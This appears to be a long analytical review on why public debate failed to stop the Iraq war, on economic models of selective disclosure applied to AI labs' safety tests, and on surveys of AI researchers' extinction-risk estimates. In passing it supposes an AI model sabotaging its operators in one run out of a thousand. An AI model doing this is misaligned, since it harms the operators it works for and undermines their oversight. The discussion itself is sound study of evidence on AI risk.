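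Nexon finds Krebs's main claim fairly persuasive but thinks it risks circular reasoning, because it could treat the administration's success in silencing its opponents as proof that no effective opposition was possible. Opponents might have done better if they had been better organized or had relied less on policy experts' technical arguments. Nexon also notes that Krebs uses psychology to explain the public's behavior but tactics to explain the politicians', although some Democrats may have kept quiet because they, like the public, feared that Bush might be right.

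One way to avoid this circularity is to look for people who did speak. According to *When Democracies Choose War* (Katz, 2017), James Baker and Brent Scowcroft publicly questioned the wisdom of attacking Iraq in the summer of 2002. Both had held high office under George H. W. Bush. They did not stop the war, but Republicans with their records could evidently raise some objections.

### Patriotism

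Jane Cramer's explanation can account for that exception. In *Militarized Patriotism* (2007), she rejects both presidential power and public fear as the reason the threat inflation worked. She argues that pressure to be patriotic silenced opponents of the war, whom she describes as a majority, in early 2002 and then caused them to lose the fight over the October resolution. She traces this pressure to two norms that took hold during the Cold War, one against debating national security and another in favor of deferring to the president on war. Cramer considers this kind of patriotism anti-democratic.

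The pressure was sometimes crude. An essay in The New York Review of Books describes television commercials that likened Tom Daschle, the Democratic leader in the Senate, to Saddam Hussein, though Daschle never seriously challenged the administration and eventually supported the war. Republican senator Trent Lott asked how Daschle dared to criticize the president "when we are fighting our war on terrorism".

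Better evidence comes from before September 11. Payne's post in Duck of Minerva reports a study by the sociologist Steven Clayman and colleagues of more than 4,600 questions that reporters asked at presidential press conferences between 1953 and 2000. Reporters were twice as likely to ask a cautious, deferential question when the subject was foreign or military rather than domestic, in both wartime and peacetime. Fear after September 11 cannot explain a pattern found in data that end in 2000. The researchers suggested two reasons for it: patriotism, and the difficulty of getting independent information about foreign affairs. Patriotism would support Cramer's explanation, while the difficulty of getting information would support Kaufmann's.

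Cramer attributes the failure to what happened to the people who made the arguments, rather than to the arguments themselves, as Krebs does. If she is right, the same objection should be safer coming from a retired general than from a senator whom opponents already call weak. Scowcroft was a retired general, but neither he nor Baker was running for office, so ordinary electoral caution would explain the difference just as well. In the AI debate, the equivalent pressure would be to ignore someone's reasons for wanting slower development and accuse them of helping a rival country.

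### Prior commitments

Trevor Thrall, another political scientist, doubts that people weigh evidence about threats as the marketplace theory requires. He thinks they judge threats by commitments they already hold, in what he calls a marketplace of values. A post on Duck of Minerva makes a similar point about Iraq, arguing that officials cannot invent a case for war from nothing because it has to fit what the public already expects and has experienced. Hussein had been an enemy for more than a decade, and in 1998 most Americans already wanted any use of force to aim at overthrowing him.

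Opinion at the start of the war partly supports Thrall. Hayes and Guardino, in *Influence from Abroad* (2013), report that more than 90 percent of Republicans favoured the invasion, while in many polls fewer than half of Democrats did. No major war in modern American history had begun with the parties' supporters so divided. Missing information alone does not easily explain why people who heard much the same news reached opposite conclusions.

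Values alone can't explain it either. The gap between the parties was around twenty points before the 1991 Gulf War and very small in the early years of the Korean, Vietnam, Kosovo and Afghan wars. Democrats and Republicans had different commitments then, too, so something in 2002–03 must have made those commitments influence their views of the war. Thrall's account is still useful because it predicts that, where it holds, corrections will change few minds and opinions about a threat will follow opinions about other things. If it holds for AI, someone's attitude to big technology companies would predict their view of extinction risk better than their knowledge of the evidence would.

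### The power to name a threat

Securitization theory departs further from the market model. In this theory, an issue becomes a matter of security when someone with authority presents it as a threat to survival and an audience accepts this, whether or not the claim is accurate. That acceptance then justifies measures people would normally resist.

*The perils of realist advocacy and the promise of securitization theory* applies this to Mearsheimer and Walt, who had argued in 2002 that the United States could contain Iraq. Both are realists, who explain international politics in terms of power. Ironically, according to the article, they relied on a liberal model of debate that plays power down. Their neoconservative opponents, who favoured the war, used appeals to national identity and shared emotion against them.

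This criticism applies less to Kaufmann than it might seem, since control of intelligence and the authority of the White House are both kinds of power. Securitization theory also has a gap, because authoritative speakers often fail to persuade, as a post on Duck of Minerva points out. American politicians warned of a Chinese threat for decades before many people began to accept the idea, and the military repeatedly said that climate change endangers national security without convincing hawks who usually defer to it. Franklin Roosevelt was a better orator than George W. Bush but had more trouble convincing people. Securitization theorists therefore need to predict which audiences will accept a warning, and from whom.

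### Honest error or political pressure

All these explanations concern what happened after the intelligence agencies had reported, but there is also a dispute about why the agencies were wrong. Kaufmann partly blamed officials who pressed analysts for useful answers. Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied the failure for the government, thinks the evidence does not support this.

Jervis (2010), in *Why Intelligence Fails*, says an intelligence failure can mean either that an estimate turned out to be wrong or that analysts made poor use of the information they had. The Iraq estimates were plainly wrong. Jervis agrees that the analysts also made significant errors, but he considers their inferences reasonable on the whole. At several points, those inferences explained the available information better than the alternatives that proved correct. He argues that better analysis would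 have made the agencies less certain but would not have led them to a fundamentally different conclusion. He thinks many critics assume that the analysts must have reasoned badly because their answer was wrong.

Joshua Rovner, writing about the same episode for FPRI, an American foreign-policy think tank, gives pressure a much larger role. Direct politicization means bullying analysts into giving the desired answer, while indirect politicization means signalling which answer leaders want and the consequences of giving it or not. In 2002 officials repeatedly asked analysts the same questions. The former CIA official Vincent Cannistraro said that some ambitious analysts start to look where their political masters keep pointing. Analysts could have responded to such signals even though none told the Senate committee that they had changed a judgment under pressure.

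Rovner's examples come from the estimate of October 2002, which put Iraq's chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 tons. No previous estimate had gone above 100 tons. The agencies had no new information and based the upper figure on the size of the stockpile before the Gulf War. They also stated for the first time, without qualification, that Iraq possessed biological weapons. Their judgment that Iraq could produce such weapons without outside help rested on a defector with questionable motives and a journal article about the country's biotechnology industry.

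In Britain, staff in the prime minister's office worried that readers of the government's September 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons would notice how much of it was assertion. Daniel Pruce, who worked on communications there, suggested that the more the government advertised that unsupported claims came from intelligence, the better. His advice concerned presentation, so it reveals little about what the intelligence analysts believed.

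Jervis and Rovner both think that analysts had reasons to suspect Iraq and that the final estimates were too certain, but they disagree about what removed the doubt. The aluminium tubes support Jervis's explanation, because the CIA misjudged them before the White House campaign. Rovner's explanation is supported by the 500 tons and by the difference he finds between internal papers and estimates for policymakers. The internal papers continued to record how ambiguous the data were, while the estimates became less cautious, as the CIA's director, George Tenet, later admitted. Analysts who had honestly misread the evidence should have been as confident in private as they were in front of their superiors. Anyone with access to a frontier lab's internal papers could compare them with its system cards in the same way.

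Publishing an estimate also made it harder to correct, because the agencies would have had to admit publicly that they had been wrong. Rovner finds that neither the American nor the British agencies seriously reconsidered when inspectors began sending back the first new data in four years. Tyler Drumheller, the CIA's division chief for Europe, spent months trying to follow up on Naji Sabri, Iraq's foreign minister, whom French intelligence had recruited. Sabri reported through intermediaries that Iraq had no mobile biological weapons plants and would need at least 18 to 24 months to build a crude nuclear warhead, even with imported material. When one of Drumheller's subordinates asked for a meeting at headquarters to review Sabri's reporting, the reply was that it was no longer about intelligence but "about regime change." Jervis holds that expectations shape what people see in evidence.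 This might explain why colleagues distrusted Sabri, but it hardly explains the reply about regime change.

Neither analytic error nor pressure on analysts explains why the White House wanted the war. Kaufmann writes that Bush and his top officials were determined from early 2001 to change the regime in Iraq. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* adds that neither Bush nor Rice read the whole October estimate at the time, and that the public campaign began before the estimate was written. Jervis doubts that an estimate faithful to the evidence would have changed the decision. In The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*, he writes that presidents still want certainty because they need to sell a policy and to sleep at night. The agencies' mistakes better explain what Congress and the public believed.

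### Whose dissent reached the news

Indexing is the tendency of news media to report only the range of views held by leading officials. Bennett, Lawrence and Livingston argue in *When the Press Fails* that it happens because reporters judge what counts as a story by who has power, and give sustained attention to people who seem able to change the outcome. The American press therefore covers a policy well when Congress, the courts or the administration are already arguing about it. Otherwise, reporters tend to mention outside challenges once and move on, however good the evidence behind them.

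One of their examples is the campaign to sell the war. In September 2002, the White House chief of staff, Andrew Card, told the *New York Times* why the campaign had waited until after the summer: "From a marketing point of view, you don't introduce new products in August." Reporters focused on whether Bush could get his way and made little effort to check whether the campaign's claims were true. About a year later, the *Washington Post* described the White House group that had planned the publicity, but other news organizations did not follow up. When Senator Edward Kennedy finally accused the administration of marketing the war like a political product, Republicans called him unpatriotic, and the coverage shifted to the quarrel between the parties.

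Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino put this account to a harder test in *Whose Views Made the News?* (2010), which analysed all 1,434 stories about Iraq on the evening news of ABC, CBS and NBC from 1 August 2002 to 19 March 2003. As indexing predicts, administration officials were the most frequent sources, the coverage leaned towards war, and viewers heard almost nothing from opposition Democrats or anti-war groups. But the networks often reported opposition from abroad, especially from Iraq and countries such as France that wanted a diplomatic solution.

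An earlier draft covered 908 stories on ABC and CBS, according to Good Authority's *Was There Bias in Media Coverage of the March to War* (2008). In figures relayed by CBS News' *Selling The War, Part CCXVI*, 34 percent of quotations supported the war, 35 percent were neutral and 30 percent opposed it. Hussein and his officials supplied 40 percent of the opposing quotations, other foreign sources 17 percent and the UN 8 percent. About one in eight of all quotations therefore came from the Iraqi government opposing the war. The CBS item overstates the foreign share when it describes nearly all the opposing quotations as foreign, since the three groups add up to 65 percent.

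The result counts against the simplest version of indexing, in which domestic officials set the limits of the news. A broader version could still hold if foreign governments also had power over events. Hayes and Guardino argue that they did, at least as reporters saw it, and that reporters turned to foreign sources for conflict and balance when they could not find them in Washington. Bennett and colleagues think reporters saw the UN and European opponents as too weak to stop the war, and so never built a serious challenge around them. Both accounts can be right, because the networks could quote a French minister who wanted more diplomacy without checking whether the tubes were suitable for a centrifuge.

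In the draft, Hayes and Guardino supposed that viewers would discount such critics, above all Hussein. But in *The Influence of Foreign Voices on U.S. Public Opinion* (2011), they combined an analysis of news coverage with opinion surveys and concluded that foreign opposition led some Democrats and independents to oppose the invasion. They expect this effect when a foreign argument fits a person's existing values and domestic politicians are not making it prominently. That would explain the unusual gap between the parties, because people with the prior commitments Thrall describes had something in the news to respond to. However, Democrats who already distrusted Bush might have turned against his war without hearing from France, and it is hard to separate the two influences.

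If Hayes and Guardino are right, critics from outside a national consensus can change minds even when the press gives domestic critics little room. In Britain, many politicians opposed the war, but the government still went to war. News coverage of dissent may be necessary for the marketplace of ideas to work, but it was not enough to stop the American or British government.

### Telling the causes apart

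Jervis agrees with Kaufmann that studying failures alone cannot show which causes mattered. Katz compares five wars: France in Indochina, Nixon's war in Vietnam, the Falklands, Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon, and Iraq. He argues that public opinion becomes active when prominent people challenge a leader's justification for fighting. His cases include other countries and wars before September 11, but all five governments fought, so he has no case in which debate prevented a war.

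Several causes can also operate together and produce similar evidence. Informed critics, for instance, may stay silent because of rhetorical coercion, patriotic pressure or fear for their jobs. The observations below would help distinguish these causes in other debates, including the one about AI.

| Proposed cause | What would reveal it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Control of evidence | Critics who see the withheld evidence can refute the claim, and opinion shifts once it is public | Opinion stays the same after full disclosure |
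| Rhetorical coercion after a shock | People who doubt the claim in private stop saying so after the shock, whatever their standing | Critics make the supposedly unusable argument and win support |
| Patriotic pressure | Replies attack critics' loyalty, and people with military or similar credentials speak more freely | Critics without such credentials speak just as freely |
| Prior values | People who see the same evidence divide along existing political lines | Corrections move people on both sides |
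| Power to name a threat | The same warning succeeds or fails depending on who gives it | Audiences respond alike to weak and powerful speakers |
| Honest analytic error | Private assessments are as confident as public ones, and disinterested experts make the same mistake | Confidence rises without new evidence when leaders need it |
| Political pressure on analysts | Assessments become more certain as they move from internal papers to leaders and the public | The mistaken view was already firm before leaders showed any interest |
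| Indexing | Scrutiny rises and falls with disagreement among powerful people | Reporters keep pursuing a well-supported challenge that no powerful person has taken up |

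## Formal models of when debate between interested parties finds the truth

Readers of the October 2002 public estimate of Iraq's weapons could not tell that the administration had withheld forty caveats and dissents. Had they known, they could have guessed that the missing passages weakened the case for war. Economists have studied this kind of guess since about 1980, using models in which someone with a stake in a decision holds evidence that the decision maker lacks. The models help them work out when self-interest alone is enough to get the evidence disclosed.

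### Silence as an admission

The economist Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagined a salesman who has data on his product and a buyer who does not. The salesman may be vague or say nothing, but he cannot lie, because the buyer can check what he says. Milgrom proved that the salesman ends up revealing everything that matters to the buyer, including the product's weaknesses.

The same reasoning applies to a company that has measured how dangerous its AI model is and wants to look safe. Suppose danger runs from 0 to 1 and every value is equally likely beforehand. If no company published, listeners would assume the average, 0.5, so any company with a result below 0.5 would do better to publish. Listeners would then assume that silent companies had results between 0.5 and 1, or 0.75 on average, so companies below 0.75 would publish too. The average for the remaining silent companies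 would rise to 0.875, and this would continue until only a company with the worst possible result had nothing to gain by publishing. Making a vague claim fails for the same reason. In an example from the open-access textbook *Game Theory* (2015), a sceptical buyer reads "not more than 30% fat" as exactly 30 percent.

Milgrom's shorter proof starts from the fact that a salesman can always show the buyer the exact truth, so he never has to leave a worse impression than the product deserves. A buyer who understands the salesman's motives will be right on average. Since no product makes a worse impression than it deserves, and impressions are right on average, no product can make a better one either.

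Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, which appeared in a journal in 1986, asked whether competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information, as people commonly assume. They found that competition may be unnecessary if the listener is good enough, and is not generally sufficient if the listener is poor. For a single party to reveal everything, several assumptions have to hold:

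- The party has the evidence, and the listener knows that it does.
- The listener can check any statement, so the party can withhold evidence but cannot lie.
- Publishing costs nothing.
- The listener knows which facts matter and can take them all in.
- The listener knows what the party wants people to believe.
- The listener assumes the worst that is consistent with what the party has disclosed.

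Milgrom acknowledged that his version takes checking to an extreme, since the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know."

When parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition between them can lead even a trusting or ill-informed listener to the truth. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) includes a simple case in which two parties want opposite decisions, and both know the truth and can prove it. Whichever party the truth favours will publish the proof, so the listener can learn the truth without being suspicious of either party. The marketplace of ideas works in this case, but it requires both sides to hold the evidence, and critics of a frontier lab usually cannot see its unpublished tests.

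### When outsiders cannot tell whether there was a test

A company may be silent because it has nothing to report. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) uses this possibility to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would change a firm's share price without helping its competitors. An informed manager can pretend to be uninformed, and shareholders cannot prove otherwise.

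Take the same company as before, but let it hold a test result only with probability p. It publishes any result lower than the danger listeners would infer from silence, and hides any result that is higher. Call that dividing line t. A company can be silent for two reasons. With probability 1 − p it has no result, and its expected danger is 1/2. With probability p(1 − t) it has a result above t, and such results average (1 + t)/2. Listeners who understand this take the weighted average of the two, and that average must equal t, because a company whose result is exactly t gains nothing either way:

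t = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + p(1 − t) × (1 + t)/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p(1 − t)]

Multiplying out gives pt² − 2t + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is

t = (1 − √(1 − p)) ÷ p

If p is 0.5, t is about 0.59, so the company hides the worst 41 percent of the results it might obtain. If p is 0.9, t is about 0.76 and it hides the worst 24 percent. Even if p is 0.99, it hides the worst 9 percent. The company reveals everything only when listeners are certain that a result exists.

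These listeners know the company's motive and draw the correct inference on average, but they still get individual cases wrong. With p at 0.5, they estimate the danger at 0.59 when a silent company's test result was 0.95. A company that never ran a test has an expected danger of only 0.5, but they also estimate its danger at 0.59, because other companies stay silent to conceal bad results.

Now suppose the company gains by looking dangerous, perhaps because investors take danger as a sign of power. It hides low results instead. If it hides everything below s, a silent company either has no result or has one that averages s/2, and the same reasoning gives

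(1 − p)(1/2 − s) = ps²/2

This is a special case of a general condition that *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) adapts from earlier work on Dye's model. The solution is s = 1 − t, the mirror image of the first case. When p is 0.5, the company hides results below about 0.41, and when p is 0.9, it hides those below about 0.24. A sensible listener should now take silence as a sign of safety.

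Listeners therefore need to know whether the company wants to look safe or dangerous. Suppose they think the two motives equally likely. A company that wants to look safe hides results above some threshold, and one that wants to look dangerous hides results below the same threshold. Together, the hidden results cover the whole range evenly, so listeners learn nothing from silence and their estimate stays at 0.5. Each kind of company then hides half of its possible results, whatever p is, so even proof that a test took place no longer forces the company to disclose the result. This is a difficulty with frontier labs, which may want customers to think their models are safe and investors to think they are powerful.

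Real companies are less predictable than those in Dye's model. Bertomeu and colleagues found a good deal of bad news in company managers' earnings forecasts, which the classic models rule out. To explain it, they suppose that the cost of disclosure varies among companies and that outsiders cannot see it. A company might disclose bad news, for instance, because it expects a lawsuit if it stays silent. So a lab's decision to publish an alarming result does not prove that it wants to look dangerous or that it has published everything else.

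### Rivals with evidence of their own

A company's critics often have evidence, but not the same evidence as the company. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) keeps Dye's assumption that any party may have nothing to show, but lets several interested parties each hold separate evidence. If publishing and hiding are both free, the presence of rivals does not change what a party reveals. If the danger score is a probability, the company in the example still hides every score above 0.59, however many critics have run their own tests. The critics help the listener only by adding their own evidence.

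A penalty for hiding evidence changes this. In January 2015, American regulators fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of claims of death and injury over eleven years. A company that risks such a penalty will hide a result only if it gains more from leaving the listener with a false impression than it expects to lose from the penalty. A rival's evidence tends to bring the listener's beliefs closer to the truth, so the company gains less by hiding results and publishes more of them.

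If disclosure is costly, perhaps because it helps competitors copy a product, a rival in the debate makes companies less open. Some companies stay silent even though silence makes them look worse than they are, because correcting the impression costs too much. More stay silent when a rival's evidence is likely to correct part of it for free. A listener can end up worse off with two parties than with one, even if the two want opposite things. Outside testing of AI models should therefore make labs more open where concealment is costly, but it may make them less open where their main worry is the cost of disclosure.

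### Misleading people with true results

In the models so far, interested parties mislead the listener only by withholding evidence. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) models a tactic from the tobacco industry's campaigns that misleads using only published evidence. Scientists compare an established treatment, which works half the time, with a new one that works slightly more often, but they don't know whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. Those who favour the new treatment test it and share every result. Policy makers start out doubting it, run no tests, and hear from only some of the scientists. A propagandist reads all the scientists' results and passes on to the policy makers only those that make the new treatment look worse.

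Under many settings of this model, the scientists become more than 99 percent sure of the truth while the policy makers become nearly certain of the opposite, even though nobody fakes or suppresses a result.

The propagandist relies on honest studies that point the wrong way by chance. Suppose the new treatment works 55 percent of the time and each study has ten trials. About 26 percent of honest studies will show fewer than five successes and so point the wrong way. Another 23 percent will show exactly five, so only about half of all studies will point the right way.

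Twenty such studies would typically contain 110 successes and 90 failures. If the true success rate is either 55 or 45 percent, each success multiplies the odds in favour of 55 percent by 11/9, and each failure divides them by the same amount. The 20 extra successes therefore multiply the odds by about 55. A policy maker who began 25 percent sure that the new treatment's success rate was 55 percent would end up about 95 percent sure.

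About five of the twenty studies would be misleading, with perhaps 17 successes and 33 failures between them. A policy maker who saw only those five would be about 1 percent sure. One who read all twenty, then received the five again from the propagandist and counted them as new evidence, would be about 43 percent sure. Weatherall and colleagues allow this double counting because repetition makes evidence more persuasive in real life. When they removed it, the propagandist had less influence, especially on policy makers who heard from many scientists.

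Larger studies are less likely to mislead, so they give the propagandist fewer results to use. At the same 55 percent success rate, about 13 percent of 100-trial studies show fewer than 50 successes, but only 0.07 percent of 1,000-trial studies show fewer than 500. Misleading results are also rarer when the true effect is larger. If the treatment worked 70 percent of the time, only about 5 percent of ten-trial studies would mislead. A sponsor who can afford 1,000 trials therefore does best to split them into the smallest possible studies, since 1,000 single-trial studies would produce about 450 failures that the sponsor could publish. Adding scientists does not necessarily help, because if policy makers still hear from the same number, a larger field mostly gives the propagandist more misleading results to choose from.

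Collecting more data does not help if a study measures the wrong thing. Weatherall and colleagues describe a class of heart drugs that looked very successful in industry-funded studies of whether they reduced irregular heartbeats, a stand-in for preventing heart failure. Later studies that counted deaths found that the drugs substantially increased them. Similarly, thousands of trials of whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests would reveal little about what the same model does when it works for hours on its own.

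The policy makers in this model take every result at face value, whereas Milgrom's buyer would ask why the propagandist had chosen these five studies. If the buyer knew there were twenty, he would infer that the other fifteen were less helpful to the propagandist. Much of the disagreement between the two models therefore comes from how suspicious the people in them are. But more suspicion is not always better. Weatherall and colleagues note that some reasonable-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided.

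Either side of the AI debate can use this tactic, since one person can circulate only the tests an AI model failed and another only the tests in which it misbehaved. But the formal model concerns an average rate, which does not settle every question about danger. If an AI model sabotages its operators in one run out of a thousand, reporting only that run exaggerates how often sabotage happens but correctly shows that it can happen.

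### Applying the models to AI

The models assume there is an agreed way to work out how much a given result should change a listener's mind. This is roughly true for a test of whether an AI model can break into a computer network, but there is no accepted way to turn a test result into a probability of human extinction. The models also hold the question fixed, so they cannot represent issue manipulation.

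The models also leave out authority and identity. Their listeners give a verified result the same weight whoever presents it, but in March 2003 many Americans had already decided whether to believe Vice President Cheney or the weapons inspectors. No one in the models risks being called unpatriotic for publishing.

Limited attention appears in one version of Milgrom's game, where the buyer can absorb only some of the salesman's data. The salesman shows the best items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. This works because the buyer knows how many items there are. Someone who did not know would be easy to fool. For example, a company could run twenty safety tests on a model that passes each one half the time, then publish only three passes. The model is almost certain to pass at least that many. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*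 (2026) points out that sellers also delay bad news or bury it in complexity. But in *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), the firm in Dye's model discloses more often when noise is added to the way its audience reads information.

One of several conditions that can be checked is whether outsiders can verify a claim about a particular AI model. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that outsiders generally could not use public documentation and ordinary access to confirm that the model a provider had evaluated was the one it was serving to customers. A lab's published result might therefore be accurate but concern a different version from the one customers use.

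The public can also learn that a test took place without learning its findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses contracts under which a company could block an outside evaluator's findings but would still have to disclose the purpose and dates of the work. In Dye's model, this would raise p to 1 for that assessment, and listeners who knew the company wanted to look safe could treat a blocked report as bad news. *Embedded Assessments* raises the opposite worry, that people might take the company's participation as a sign that its practices were adequate.

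Readers of a published test can look for the number of trials and ask how many other tests the company ran. Any penalties for concealment are on record. A lab's motives and its audience's scepticism are harder to establish, although researchers could survey people about what they would conclude if a company tested its model and published nothing.

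## Surveys: how far AI experts disagree about the danger

Debate can correct a false claim only if somebody qualified disagrees with it. Surveys of researchers are the simplest way to find out whether qualified people disagree about AI risk, and roughly how many are on each side.

### The 2023 baseline

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of people who had published in 2022 at six leading AI conferences and journals. The researchers offered $50 for taking part and got 2,778 replies. Each respondent saw only some of the questions, and 1,321 answered one about the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. The median answer was 5 percent, and the mean was 16.2 percent.

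The median is the middle answer, so at least half of the respondents said 5 percent or less. The mean is more than three times as high because a minority gave very high answers. Five people who answered 0, 1, 5, 15 and 60 percent would produce the same median and mean, and without the 60 percent answer the mean would drop to about 5. The middle half of the survey's answers covered 19 percentage points, so at least a quarter of respondents said 19 percent or more.

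The 5 percent chance of extinction that headlines attributed to researchers is the median estimate, not a consensus. Someone who doesn't know which respondents to believe should lean towards the mean, because trusting them all equally amounts to averaging their probabilities. But the mean also gives careless answers full weight, and a person who writes "50 percent" to mean "no idea" raises it a lot.

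Nearly everyone answered a related question about the long-run effect of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. About 1,000 respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, while about 1,100 gave it less than 5 percent. Sixty-four percent gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. For the next five years, 35 percent preferred slower progress and 38 percent preferred faster. Of those asked, 55 percent thought that people's concerns about future AI risks come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research.

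### Wording and non-response

| Outcome | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming machines come to outdo people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

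Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any cause, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, and those who read about a specific cause may have found the disaster easier to picture. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from a related study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on the form of the question. The graduates gave far lower estimates when they first saw the odds of other unlikely events. A difference between 5 and 10 percent therefore means very little.

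Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them reflected a "doomer" point of view and that some required respondents to assume superior machines will one day exist. The second complaint is fair for the question in the last row of the table, but the other three don't make that assumption. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part and regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Critics also pointed to funding from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement much concerned with AI risk. Katja Grace replied that at least one survey should ask whether researchers fear extinction, and that she had written a long piece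 on the arguments against expecting it.

Only 15 percent of the people who received the invitation replied. If sceptics like Dietterich were less likely to reply than worried researchers, the averages are too high. To check, Grace and colleagues looked up the careers of 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61 percent as likely to reply as the average person on the list, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation, had guessed that busy senior people would not reply, and the citation figure supports her guess. But Grace and colleagues could not compare the opinions of the two groups this way, so they could not tell whether sceptics were less likely to reply.

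Non-response can distort the percentages in a survey, but not the number of respondents who gave each answer. Even if all of the nearly 15,700 people who did not reply think there is no danger, the thousand or so who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 percent chance would still make up 5 or 6 percent of everyone invited. The same reasoning applies to the 1,100 on the other side. Many qualified people are therefore on each side of this question, whatever the non-respondents think.

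### Does knowledge cause worry, or worry knowledge?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looks for the reasons behind experts' risk estimates by surveying AI specialists on their beliefs and their knowledge of safety research. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of the people on his list had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He added about 100 doctoral students, some 20 contacts from LinkedIn, and fellows of the Cambridge safety programme that funded his work, who made up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

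He found two clusters of opinion. Some respondents saw future AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, and thought the risks were overstated. Others expected advanced AI to develop its own drives, such as self-preservation. The clusters overlapped a good deal. About 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

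People in the "tool" cluster knew less about safety research. The test covered scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents who knew this concept well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41 percent of the rest. The test also covered instrumental convergence, the idea that capable AIs will pursue certain intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, whatever their final goal. About 63 percent of the sample had never heard of it or knew only the name.

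The connection is weaker than these figures suggest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the opinion that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in that opinion. The connection may also come partly from a handful of safety researchers, who were both the best informed about safety concepts and the most worried. The average scores Field reports for them are all multiples of one-seventh, so probably only seven answered those questions.

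Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature, but people who are already worried have more reason to read it. Similarly, people who can explain what a rising sign is probably believe in astrology more than average, but that doesn't show that learning the term would persuade sceptics. The safety terms on Field's test also come from the worried side's literature, and he did not test whether worried respondents knew the best arguments against their view.

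The 2023 survey has the same pattern and the same ambiguity. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median 9 percent chance of extinction, against 5 percent for those who had thought little. One table in the paper has an error that exaggerates the difference. It lists 71 percent of the first group as giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance, against 34 percent of the second, but another table puts the first group's median for that outcome at only 5 percent. The 71 seems to have been swapped with a 41 in the row above, and 41 against 34 would fit the overall figure of 38 percent.

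An experiment can separate the two explanations, and Field ran a small one. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of three short warnings about technology or a short news article that did not mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people remained by that stage, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Respondents also read for less than five minutes, which is a poor substitute for knowing a subject well.

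A talk at Harvard in March 2026 had a bigger effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after hearing Nate Soares present his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is the president of a research institute that warns of extinction from AI. The median estimate of the risk rose from about 50 percent to about 70 percent. Of the 15 people who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. So hearing the case can raise concern among newcomers, at least briefly. But this audience had chosen to attend, no comparison group heard a different speaker, and some people may have given the answers they thought others expected.

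A better test would recruit researchers who had not chosen to study AI safety and randomly assign half of them to spend several weeks studying its main concepts and the best objections to them. The other half would take an unrelated course. If knowledge raises concern, the first group should end up more worried than the second and remain so months later. Worried people may also, or instead, seek out knowledge. In that case, a survey that followed the same researchers for years should find that the worried ones went on to read more. If this is the only effect, the two groups in the experiment should end up equally worried.

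### Newer surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the most regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 1,400 members of the public. The institute uses "expert" broadly. In its *Wave 2* (2025), 63 of the 277 experts who answered were computer scientists and 97 worked at policy think tanks.

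For the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel estimated in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population over a five-year period. If AI progress is rapid up to 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 1 percent by 2030, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. If progress is slow, the figures are 0.08, 1 and 2 percent. Two people who agree on the risk at each speed of progress can therefore give estimates for 2100 that differ fivefold, because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. In their written reasons, panellists also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a tenth of humanity died.

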